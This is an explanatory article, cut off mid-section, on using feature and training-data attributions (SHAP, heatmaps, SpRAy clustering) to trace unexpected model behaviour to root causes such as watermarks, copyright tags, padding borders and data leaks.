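# Root-cause debugging of machine learning models using explanations: tracing unexpected attributions to training data and features

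## What explanations show and when one counts as unexpected

In root-cause debugging with explanations, an analyst looks for faults in a machine learning model by computing an explanation of how it reaches its predictions, identifying a pattern that should not be there, and tracing it to particular training examples, features or lines of code. The analyst can start from a correct prediction if the model reached it in a strange way, whereas ordinary error analysis starts from a wrong one.

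In supervised learning, training data is a collection of past cases, each with *features*, which are the measured inputs (a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel), and a *label*, which is the answer the model should learn to predict. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are close to the labels. The fitted model is a function $f$ that turns feature values $x_1,\dots,x_d$ into a prediction. If $f$ is linear, $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, people can read its coefficients directly, but they can't read a thousand decision trees or a neural network that way, so they compute explanations instead.

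### Forms of explanation

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts explanation methods by whether they attribute a model's behavior to input features, training examples, or internal components such as neurons. Debugging relies mostly on the first two, because an analyst can look up and correct features and training examples.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it moved one prediction. The best-known kind comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which set $S$ of employees turns up for work. An employee's share is the extra profit she brings, averaged over the groups she might join:

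$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the full set of employees, the fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$, and $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of $i$. To explain a model, we replace employees with features and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known.

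With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

Suppose a hospital model predicts a risk of 10% for a patient with neither diabetes nor kidney disease, 20% with diabetes alone, 30% with kidney disease alone and 60% with both. The patient has both, and the calculation treats a disease as absent when its status is unknown. Diabetes adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. Kidney disease adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. Together they account for the 50 points between 10% and 60%. The value of 20 for diabetes is correct, though it might look suspicious to an analyst who knows that diabetes alone adds 10 points. The two diseases together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value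 splits that extra equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that computes Shapley values for models, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the known features, and prove that among attributions that add up across features, only Shapley values have three properties: the scores plus a base value sum to the prediction (local accuracy), an absent feature scores zero (missingness), and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). Computing these values exactly requires a sum over every subset of features, which is generally infeasible for large models. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found a fast, exact algorithm for models built from decision trees. They then combined explanations of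 many single predictions to describe the whole model. A common summary of this kind is the mean absolute attribution, which is the average size of a feature's scores, ignoring their signs.

A fitted model needs a value for every feature, so the method must fill in the features it treats as unknown. These values usually come from background data, a set of reference inputs against which the method measures every attribution. The choice of background can greatly change the attributions, as *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) demonstrates with a model that adds four numbers. For the input 1, 2, 3, 4 and a background of zeros, the Shapley values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a different background, the same model and input yield −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, starting from a base value of 20.36. Each set of scores, added to its base value, gives the correct total of 10.

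The linear case explains where those negative numbers come from. Suppose one draws the stand-ins without regard to the known features. Revealing feature $j$ then replaces its background mean $\mu_j$ with its actual value $x_j$. The output changes by the same amount whichever features came earlier, so there is nothing left to average:

$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\mu_j)$$

In the TrustyAI example every coefficient is 1, so the second background must have averaged about 5 in each feature. An input of 1 sits about 4 below that. (The base value here has to be the mean prediction, $\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j\mu_j$. Lundberg and Lee's printed corollary has only the intercept, and with that the scores do not in general add up.)

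Under this formula, a feature with a positive coefficient can correctly get a negative attribution, which matters when looking for wrong signs. If each year of age adds 0.02 to a risk score and the background patients average 60 years old, a 45-year-old gets an attribution of −0.30 for age.

Some models need no separate explainer. An additive model has the form

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j),$$

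where $E[y]$ is the expected outcome and $g$, the link function, converts it to a scale on which contributions add (log-odds, for a yes-or-no outcome). Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve showing what feature $j$ contributes at each of its values. One could raise any curve and lower $\beta_0$ to match, so modellers usually centre the curves to average zero over the population. Without interaction terms, and with that population as background data, the height of a centred curve at $x_j$ is exactly the feature's Shapley value on the link scale. The linear formula is the special case where the curve is a straight line. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, work with explainable boosting machines, additive models that build their curves from many small decision trees. Older additive models often used smooth splines; tree-built curves pick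 up finer detail, and they can jump.

For an image, the features are pixels, and a feature attribution drawn over them is a heatmap. Many heatmap methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each pixel changes. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input image.

Training data attribution uses influence functions or other methods to estimate how much each training example contributed to some model behaviour, then ranks the examples by contribution. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) combine it with feature attribution to link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images. They found harmful examples behind misclassifications, as well as patch-shaped shortcuts (signals that predict the label in the training data but have no valid connection to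 the task) that conventional attribution methods had missed.

### Departures from a stated expectation

An explanation is unexpected when it departs from a stated expectation, which may come from domain knowledge, similar cases or the model's earlier behaviour. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower term, "counterintuitive", for an explanation that contradicts what expert users already know. It treats conflicts between the explanations of similar cases separately, as instability. For debugging, both count as unexpected, since either can start an investigation.

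Practitioners seem to want help stating what they expect from a model. In an interview for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), one participant described forcing a curve to rise steadily, seeing accuracy fall, and lacking the tools to find out "why is the model not monotonic when I think it should be". The study proposes interfaces in which people state their expectations and then see where the model differs from them.

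It helps to decide what to expect before looking at the attributions, because clever people can explain almost any sign once they have seen it. Economists have long dealt with regression coefficients that have the wrong sign, and *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) collects forty examples of how a misleading sign can arise. Kennedy repeats an anecdote about economists who spent an entire seminar explaining a wrong sign and discovered afterwards that their software had reversed the coding of the outcome.

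More formally, Kennedy treats the sign of a key variable as a test statistic for the whole model. A significantly wrong sign is grounds to reject the hypothesis that the model is correctly specified. The power of this test is hard to work out because the alternative could be nearly anything. So a wrong sign is a good reason to investigate, but a right sign is much weaker reassurance than it feels like.

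An explanation can depart from expectations by having the wrong sign, size, shape or location. As an example of a wrong sign, Kennedy cites a survey that asked women whether they smoked and traced them twenty years later. The smokers were more likely to be alive, probably because they were mostly younger, and adding age to the model resolved the puzzle.

An attribution of the wrong size is harder to spot, because people rarely have a number in mind. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) concerns models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. On the ASSISTments 2009 dataset, a feature recording the student's recent accuracy had a mean absolute attribution of 1.384, the largest of thirteen features. Recent accuracy should matter, so the sign and even the high rank looked plausible. But the size was wrong because exercises that involved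 several skills appeared as duplicate rows, and each duplicate added the current answer to a feature that was supposed to include only past answers.

A curve has the wrong shape when it jumps, dips or goes flat where it should be smooth or rise steadily. In the pneumonia model of Chen, Tan and colleagues, the shape function for heart rate is high at both extremes, as a doctor would expect. Between 38 and 125 beats per minute, it is flat and adds 0.22 to the risk score, even though most healthy people fall in that range. The dataset contained no patients with heart rates in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because it was normal, and was recorded as zero.

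A heatmap shows a wrong location when the highlighted pixels lie on the background or a caption instead of the object. An experiment in *Feature salience* by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) suggests that this kind of departure needs the most caution. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. The first version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each, and the third had none. The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark. On a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark no longer helped distinguish cats from dogs.

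Heatmaps from all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for every network, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the marked area received, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps looked similar to the output of a simple edge detector. A highlighted watermark is therefore a reason to test whether the model relies on it, but is poor evidence of that reliance by itself.

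### Odd explanations and wrong predictions

A prediction can be correct even if its explanation is odd, or wrong even if its explanation looks normal. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) separates the "what" of a task, getting from input to answer, from the "how", the cues that the model uses on the way. A classifier that recognises cars by the highway behind them can score very well on held-out photographs if those photographs also show cars on highways. Accuracy will not reveal the problem until the test photographs include cars in other places, such as a field.

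The heart-rate curve is a purer case. If hospitals keep entering zero for every normal heart rate, no patient's recorded value will fall in the strange flat region, and the model may keep predicting accurately indefinitely. It becomes dangerous when a hospital starts recording the real values.

In the other direction, a model can be wrong while its explanation looks fine. A patient rated low-risk sometimes dies, even though the attributions behind the rating may be sensible. Explanations can also look ordinary despite a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found that heatmaps barely changed when an example's training label was flipped. Kennedy describes a 1997 economics study which found that more police meant significantly less crime, as most people would expect. A later check showed that the author had multiplied where he should have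 divided in one step of the data preparation, and correcting this left no significant effect. Someone would probably have checked sooner if the study had found the opposite sign.

### Root cause, symptom and contributing factor

An unexpected pattern in an explanation is a symptom. Its root cause is a specific defect whose correction, with all else kept the same, removes the pattern. Because this definition is counterfactual, inspecting a plot alone cannot establish a root cause. Establishing one requires correcting the suspected defect, refitting the model and computing the explanation again.

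The knowledge-tracing case comes close to this ideal. After the dataset was rebuilt without the leak, the recent-accuracy feature's mean absolute attribution fell from 1.384 to 0.213 and its rank fell from first to fifth. An apparent difference between two datasets also disappeared, and the paper withdraws the advice on spaced review based on it. Removing duplicates also reduced the number of training rows, so the leak was not the only thing that changed, but having fewer rows is unlikely to explain a more than sixfold drop.

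*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (2021) formally defines a similar idea for models that treat groups of people unequally. A subset $S$ of the training data is a root cause of the bias if removing it and retraining with the same algorithm reduces the bias. The subset's causal responsibility is the reduction divided by the original bias, so a drop from 0.20 to 0.15 gives a responsibility of 0.25.

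That bar is low, since a subset responsible for only 2% of the bias would meet it. Such a subset seems better described as a contributing factor, meaning something that makes the pattern stronger or more likely but whose correction leaves most of it in place. Accident investigators make the same distinction. The NASA Office of Logic Design requires its analysts to identify a mishap's proximate cause, root causes and contributing factors separately. Deleting data is also less precise than correcting it, since the deleted rows may have held good information along with the bad.

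The counterfactual test cannot identify the root cause alone. Chen, Tan and colleagues point out that most models would make the same mistake about heart rate, because they interpolate between the extremes where they have data. A Bayesian model with a strong prior towards average risk might not. Changing the learning algorithm could therefore remove the bump as surely as recording the true heart rates would. The recording practice is the "defect", because entering zero for a living patient's pulse is an error. Interpolating across a gap is normal behaviour for a learning algorithm, so it is a contributing factor.

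### Where the fault can lie

Adebayo and colleagues sort bugs by whether they enter the pipeline through the training data, the model or the input at prediction time. The training data may have defective features, labels or both. For example, a few labels may be wrong, or every bird may appear against blue sky, so that the model associates sky with birds. The model may be defective, for example when a coding error resets some of its trained parameters to their starting values. The input may be at fault because it comes from a different population or was preprocessed differently from the training data. Bad training data needs to be cleaned and the model retrained, while a coding error needs a fix to the code. When the input is at fault, the model may be sound, and the repair is needed in whatever feeds it.

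The scheme covers the model and its inputs, but not the explanation method. Bove and colleagues say that a successful explanation depends on the model, the explainer and the user, and the explainer can mislead even when the model is sound. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example of two equivalent linear models, one of which codes men as 0 and the other as 1. Against a background of zeros, being male gets an attribution of 0 in the first model and −10 in the second. Such a discrepancy comes from the explanation method, so there is nothing to fix in the data or the model.

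The remaining possibility is that only the expectation is wrong. Kennedy recommends checking this first, by reviewing the theory behind the expected sign and then the interpretation of the result, before looking for bad data. His clearest example is a regression of house prices on floor area, number of bathrooms, number of bedrooms and whether the house has a family room. The family room gets an unexpectedly negative coefficient. This coefficient describes the effect of adding a family room with the floor area held constant, so the space has to come out of the bedrooms or the dining room, and buyers may well pay less for that. The sign is correct, and changing the model to reverse it would make the model worse.

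Sometimes an unexpected explanation shows that the expectation was wrong. Bove and colleagues note that explanations that contradict expert knowledge are not necessarily failures and can lead to discoveries. Kennedy advises researchers to try to publish a wrong sign that survives every check. He points to Card and Krueger, whose 1994 study of fast-food restaurants found that employment rose after a minimum wage increase, although standard theory predicted a fall.

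## Finding unusual explanations and choosing which data points to inspect

A table with 14,407 rows and 79 features yields more than a million attributions. To find faults in them, an investigator has to select a few dozen rows or images that one person can inspect.

### Plots that show every row

Lundberg and colleagues used data from a US health survey and a tree model that predicted each person's risk of dying over twenty years. People usually start by plotting each feature's mean absolute attribution in a bar chart, but this average combines the size of a feature's effect with how many people it affects. A feature that adds 2 points to the risk score of one person in a hundred has a mean absolute attribution of 0.02, the same as a feature that adds 0.02 points to everyone's score.

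A summary plot shows the size of a feature's effects separately from how common they are. Each feature has a strip with one dot per person, positioned by attribution, so a rare strong effect appears as a long tail. In the mortality model, many medical tests had such tails, always towards higher risk. Lundberg and colleagues took this to mean that there are many ways to die early when a measurement is out of range, but few ways to live abnormally long. If they are right, a long tail towards lower risk would be a good place to start looking for faults.

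A dependence plot shows a single feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. If the model has no interactions and the method draws replacement values without regard to the known features, rows with the same value get the same attribution and the dots form a thin line. Interactions spread the dots vertically into a band. In the survey, for example, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older people.

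A point off the main band isn't necessarily an error. Lundberg and colleagues compute interaction values, which split each attribution into a main effect and an interaction with each other feature. Subtracting the interaction with age narrows the blood-pressure band. It makes sense to subtract the interactions one can explain and list the points that are still far from the rest.

### Attributions as coordinates

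A row can look ordinary in every single-feature plot and still have a strange combination of attributions. To catch these rows, one can treat a row's attributions as its coordinates, so that rows lie close together when the model reached their predictions in similar ways. Lundberg and colleagues call this a local explanation embedding. The linear formula from the previous section shows what distance means here. The background means cancel, and for two rows $x$ and $x'$

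$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert^2=\sum_j \beta_j^2\,(x_j-x'_j)^2.$$

Each feature counts in proportion to its effect on the prediction. Units don't matter, because recording weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the difference by 1,000 and divides the coefficient by the same number. Features that the model ignores drop out. This mostly helps, but it also hides any errors in those columns, which the next model trained on the table may well use.

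Lundberg and colleagues grouped the survey participants this way and found many clusters of people who shared a similar risk for similar reasons. They also reduced the attributions for 10,745 kidney-clinic visits to their two main directions of variation, which aligned with two familiar kinds of risk factor, represented by blood creatinine and urine protein. The same reduction of the raw features was far harder to interpret.

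The map was made to find medical subgroups, but it also works for debugging. One can score each row by its distance to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour and inspect the rows with the highest scores. An isolated row suggests a one-off error such as a typo. A small, tight cluster far from everything else is usually more interesting, because it suggests that the rows share a source. A search for isolated rows can miss such a cluster because each of its rows has close neighbours.

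Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the base value, so rows with extreme predictions have outlying Shapley values even when nothing is wrong with them. Comparing rows with similar predictions works better. For example, if two patients are both predicted to be 20 points above average, one because of poor kidney function and the other because of a ward code, their Shapley values will show the difference.

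### Grouping heatmaps

Looking through image heatmaps until they seem reassuring is an unreliable way to rule out shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that many heatmaps look valid simply because those images don't contain the shortcut. If a fifth of the images in a class contain it, a random sample of ten heatmaps will include no examples about one time in nine. If one image in a hundred contains it, a viewer needs about 300 heatmaps for a 95% chance of having even one example among them, and must still notice it.

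*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups heatmaps before anyone inspects them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's reactions.) The method first computes a heatmap for every image in a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. They then shrank each heatmap to a 20 × 20 grid, though grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave much the same results.

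The next step turns the heatmaps into a graph. Two heatmaps get a link, $w_{ij}=1$, if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images. Otherwise $w_{ij}=0$. Let $W$ be the matrix of links and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. The graph Laplacian is $L=D-W$, and its eigenvalues reveal how many groups there are. To see why, give each heatmap $i$ a number $u_i$ and compute

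$$u^\top L\,u=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j)^2.$$

This is zero only if every pair of linked heatmaps has the same number. When the graph consists of four unconnected groups, each group can have any number, which gives four independent solutions and therefore four eigenvalues of exactly zero.

Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the eigenvalues are small instead of zero. Take four heatmaps, A to D, with a link of weight 1 between A and B and another between C and D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of weight 0.1 between B and C changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. There are still two small values followed by a jump, called an eigengap, and the position of the jump gives the number of groups. If the groups overlap heavily, the jump disappears and the count becomes guesswork. (For real images Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian, which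 lets them compare classes of different sizes.)

The eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give each heatmap a few new coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups the heatmaps by these coordinates. A two-dimensional map of the result helps but is optional. A person then examines each cluster's heatmaps beside the original photographs and decides what they have in common, because the algorithm can't determine whether a cluster reflects a fault.

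### The horse tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises local image patterns in each region of a picture and applies a linear classifier to the summary. The two models performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks pictures of horses above other pictures) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

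The network's heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's often centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag from the same online collection. The benchmark had been widely used for years without anyone noticing the tags.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps. In one group the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it relied on the tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. These groups were presumably separate because the tag lands in a different place when pictures of different shapes are shrunk to the same grid. The same analysis put the raw photographs in a single connected group, so clustering them would not have separated the tagged ones. The network's heatmaps also formed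 a single connected group.

The researchers edited pictures to test whether the tag mattered. When they cut it out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from car to horse. They showed these edits on only a few pictures, but results on the benchmark's test set were consistent with them. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, and the network did not.

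Manual inspection had found the tag before SpRAy was run on these pictures. The horse case therefore shows that the method can recover a known fault, which is a weaker result than finding a new one.

### The aeroplane border

The new fault was in the neural network, which until then had seemed the sound one of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so the preparation script had scaled each picture and filled the empty strips by repeating its edge pixels. For many aeroplanes, this produced strips of plain blue. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without spotting anything. SpRAy showed unusually large eigengaps for aeroplanes and a small cluster of heatmaps that highlighted the top and bottom borders.

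They then filled the strips in other ways and recorded how the aeroplane score changed. The results can distinguish between several possible reasons for the highlighted border.

| Possible reason | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap method highlights borders that the network ignores | The score stays the same whatever fills the strips | Every alternative lowered the average score for aeroplane pictures |
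| The network responds to a lack of structure | Random noise lowers the score more than a random plain colour | It did, and noise lowered it the most |
| The network responds to the colour of the sky | Sky blue lowers the score less than a random plain colour | It did, by a wide margin |
| The effect is peculiar to the aeroplane pictures | Strips of plain colour do nothing for other pictures | A suitable plain colour raised their aeroplane scores |

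Both structure and colour seem to matter. The effect was also stronger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures of other objects, which get strips above and below, than for the roughly 900 portrait ones, which get them at the sides. This fits the fact that people photograph aeroplanes against the sky. The network relied partly on the border but mostly on the aeroplane itself.

The way heatmaps are prepared can determine whether such a cluster appears. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on 452 brain scans, half of them from patients with probable Alzheimer's disease. Removing the skull from the scans gave an accuracy of 77.0%, about the same as the 75.9% from a training method that steered the network towards the brain. But the heatmaps of the network trained on skull-free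 scans fell into groups that reflected the outline and volume of the brain. When the researchers warped the heatmaps onto a standard brain template before clustering, those groups merged. Alignment removes differences in position, which are mostly how a border or a corner tag shows up, so it is worth clustering the heatmaps both before and after aligning them.

### Scanning ImageNet

Reading eigenvalues by hand is feasible for 20 categories. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, wanted to scan the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so they replaced this step with a score. For a given clustering $C$ of a class's heatmaps, they compute a separability $R(C)$, which is high when the clusters' centres are far apart compared with the spread inside each cluster. They repeat this for a set $\mathbb{K}$ of clusterings and average:

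$$\tau=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C\in\mathbb{K}}R(C).$$

A class with a high $\tau$ has sharply distinct groups of heatmaps and goes to the top of the list. Laptops scored very high because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures, which showed the same computer rendered from the same angle on a white background with different patterns on its lid. One cluster of garbage truck images had a watermark. For stoles, the heatmaps of one cluster highlighted the heads of the mannequins wearing them. The carton images had two separate watermarks, one in Chinese characters and one in Latin letters.

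To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues judged by eye whether the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random classes contained a shortcut. Among the top 20, the order by $\tau$ agreed well with their judgement. Among the others, agreement was close to chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained shortcuts. They conclude that a high score is an excellent indicator of a shortcut but that a low score doesn't guarantee there is none. That seems a little generous, because the score hardly helped among the random classes, which are the fairest sample of ImageNet. However, that sample may have contained too few shortcuts to tell whether the score helps.

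A test with known answers also gave mixed results. For each of the ten digits, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of that digit's images and trained a separate network. The score identified most of the networks that had learned to use the colour. However, it was close to zero for the digit 8, although that network often misclassified other coloured digits as 8. It was high for the digit 1, where colour caused comparatively little confusion. Delzer and Bender, who used SpRAy to label images for later repair, found that SpRAy works poorly with complex features and very rare groups.

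The most distinct cluster can be harmless. For the swimming trunks class, the two clusters that contributed most to $\tau$ contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the suspicious cluster, full of bare male torsos, came third. An obvious artefact can also have little effect on accuracy. When Anders and colleagues added the garbage-truck watermark to every validation picture, accuracy barely changed, but it fell sharply when they added a jigsaw-puzzle pattern.

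The search may need explanations because looking for outliers in the network's internal activations does not always find altered pictures. Anders and colleagues tested this with a small grey patch. When they added it to pictures of other things and relabelled them as aeroplanes, outlier scores on the activations picked out the altered pictures perfectly. When they added it to a quarter of the genuine aeroplanes, the scores did no better than guessing. An aeroplane with a patch is still an aeroplane, so the only unusual thing about it may be the reason for the prediction.

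### Inspecting a listed point

Engineers use explanations in their daily work. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) interviewed 26 practitioners in medicine and policy, all of whom had used methods such as SHAP. A 2022 study of data scientists by Cabrera and colleagues describes four steps for making sense of a model, as summarised in *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025): collect examples with the model's outputs, group them, form hypotheses about the groups, and assess the hypotheses. The interviews in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) suggest that tools for linking predictions to training data should be simple and intuitive. These findings don't show how often a row listed for inspection contains a defect, which would be the most useful number for an investigator.

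Once a row is on the list, the first step is to open the raw record, from before any scaling, encoding or filling of gaps, along with the records around it. In the knowledge-tracing data from the previous section, each duplicated exercise was plausible by itself, and the fault was visible only to someone who saw the copies side by side. It also helps to mix some ordinary rows into the list. Real data has many small oddities, and if the ordinary rows have as many as the rows with strange explanations, the oddities probably aren't the cause.

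The next step is to find a few rows with nearly the same features and prediction but ordinary attributions, and note every column in which they differ from the suspect row. In a linear model, only a difference in a feature's own value can change its attribution. In a model with interactions, the difference may be in another column, as with the blood pressure of 180 at different ages. If no column differs by much, the investigator should recompute the explanation before suspecting the data, because some methods use random sampling and their results vary from run to run.

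A row's history is often more informative than its contents. Useful details include the hospital or website it came from, the device, the date, the person who labelled it and the version of the script that processed it. If nine of the ten rows in a cluster come from a clinic that supplied 5% of the data, that is a strong lead even when every value looks reasonable. The horse tags came from one picture collection, and the aeroplane borders came from a few lines of preparation code that nobody would have found by studying the original photographs.

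The final step before running any tests is to write down the rival hypotheses and what each one predicts. A test is useful only if the hypotheses predict different results. For example, both PASCAL VOC models seemed to depend on hurdles because they did better on horse pictures that contained one. The Fisher vector model did use the hurdle as a cue, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees instead. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, so the "hurdle" and "pose" hypotheses both predict better performance on them. Erasing the hurdle from the picture would distinguish the two hypotheses.

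### When the faulty explanation is the typical one

All of these searches look for explanations that differ from the rest, which is a problem if the defect affects most of the data. The linear formula shows how badly this can go. Suppose an error adds a constant $c$ to feature $j$ in a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the rows. The background mean rises by $pc$. For a given coefficient, the attribution then shifts by

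$$\beta_j c\,(1-p)\ \text{ in faulty rows}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\beta_j c\,p\ \text{ in correct rows.}$$

An outlier search easily finds faulty rows when they make up 10% of the data, because their attributions move nine times as far as those of the correct rows. If 90% of the rows are faulty, the correct rows' attributions move nine times as far, so the search lists the correct rows instead. If every row is faulty, no attributions change. In the pneumonia data, where most heart rates were false zeros, a search for unusual heart-rate attributions would probably have found the patients whose heart rates someone had actually entered.

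A stated expectation still works here because it doesn't depend on the other rows. The Fisher vector model recognised boats by the water beneath them in almost every picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured this by dividing the average positive relevance per pixel outside each object's PASCAL VOC bounding box by the average inside it. A high ratio means that the model relies on the surroundings, and the ratio for boats stood out even though hardly any single boat picture was unusual. Similarly, *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) describes networks that predict from brain recordings whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. The successful networks tended to rely on electrodes towards the front and sides of the head, and the paper identifies this shared pattern as the shortcut.

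Another option is to compare models instead of rows. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that clustering heatmaps provides no statistical test for a whole dataset. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance for each of three models, and tests whether the rankings differ by more than chance. This can catch a fault that affects every image, as long as at least one of the models doesn't have it.

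The third option is to remove the part of the input that should matter and see whether the model still works. Jouaiti and Ma (2026) did this for five datasets of clinical speech in *All I Hear is Noise?*. They were prompted by an earlier finding that silent passages alone were enough to detect Alzheimer's disease in one well-known dataset with nearly 100% accuracy. They trained classifiers on the full recordings and on the silent parts only. The scores below are for features from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network for speech, and a perfect score is 1.

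| Dataset | Task | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech control) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The TORGO result looks alarming because silence should contain no sign of a speech disorder. UCLASS has no healthy speakers, so its result only shows that the recording site is audible in the background, but that is how such a shortcut could arise. The other three rows are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. About three quarters of the DAIC-WOZ participants were not depressed, and a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66 on a sample with those proportions. The scores for silence and the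 full recording may match there mainly because neither is very informative. In MDVR-KCL, the score for silence was clearly lower than for the full recording.

The test sets were also small. Jouaiti and Ma held out about a fifth of the speakers, which was three people for TORGO and about seven for MDVR-KCL. On MDVR-KCL, the silence-only score after noise removal was 0.87 with one set of audio features and between 0.54 and 0.60 with the other two.

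For TORGO, Jouaiti and Ma also computed Shapley values for 88 standard acoustic features. The most important ones described loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings as well as on the speaker. They therefore equalised the loudness of all the recordings and retrained the classifier. The attributions moved to other properties of the sound, but the score rose from 0.82 to 0.83 on full recordings and from 0.90 to 0.92 on silence. Loudness may have been a shortcut, but the classifier did just as well without it, and Jouaiti and Ma have not identified the remaining cues.

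## Odd attributions produced by the explanation method itself

An investigator with a list of strange rows should check the explanation method before the data. Correcting the data will not remove an oddity that the method created, and recomputing an attribution is usually much faster than tracing a record back to its source. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain predictions for 9,000 borrowers with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any kind of model by sampling. At that rate of about ten seconds per borrower, rerunning a dozen suspicious rows would take about two minutes.

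Rerunning an explanation can change which features it ranks highest. Hwang and colleagues explained why a model had refused an applicant a loan, and the three most important features were the credit amount, the existing credit lines and the loan duration. When they reran the explanation with the same model and applicant, the top three were savings, checking account status and credit history. The model's refusal was unchanged and highly confident. An analyst who had seen only the first run might have wasted time investigating how the bank records loan durations.

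### Background data and sampling error

Part of this variation comes from the background data. Analysts usually draw a small random sample of training rows as the background, and the documentation of the SHAP software suggests 100. In the linear formula, $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, such a sample gives only an estimate of the mean $\mu_j$. If the feature has standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and the sample has $K$ rows, the attribution has a standard error of

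$$\frac{|\beta_j|\,\sigma_j}{\sqrt K}.$$

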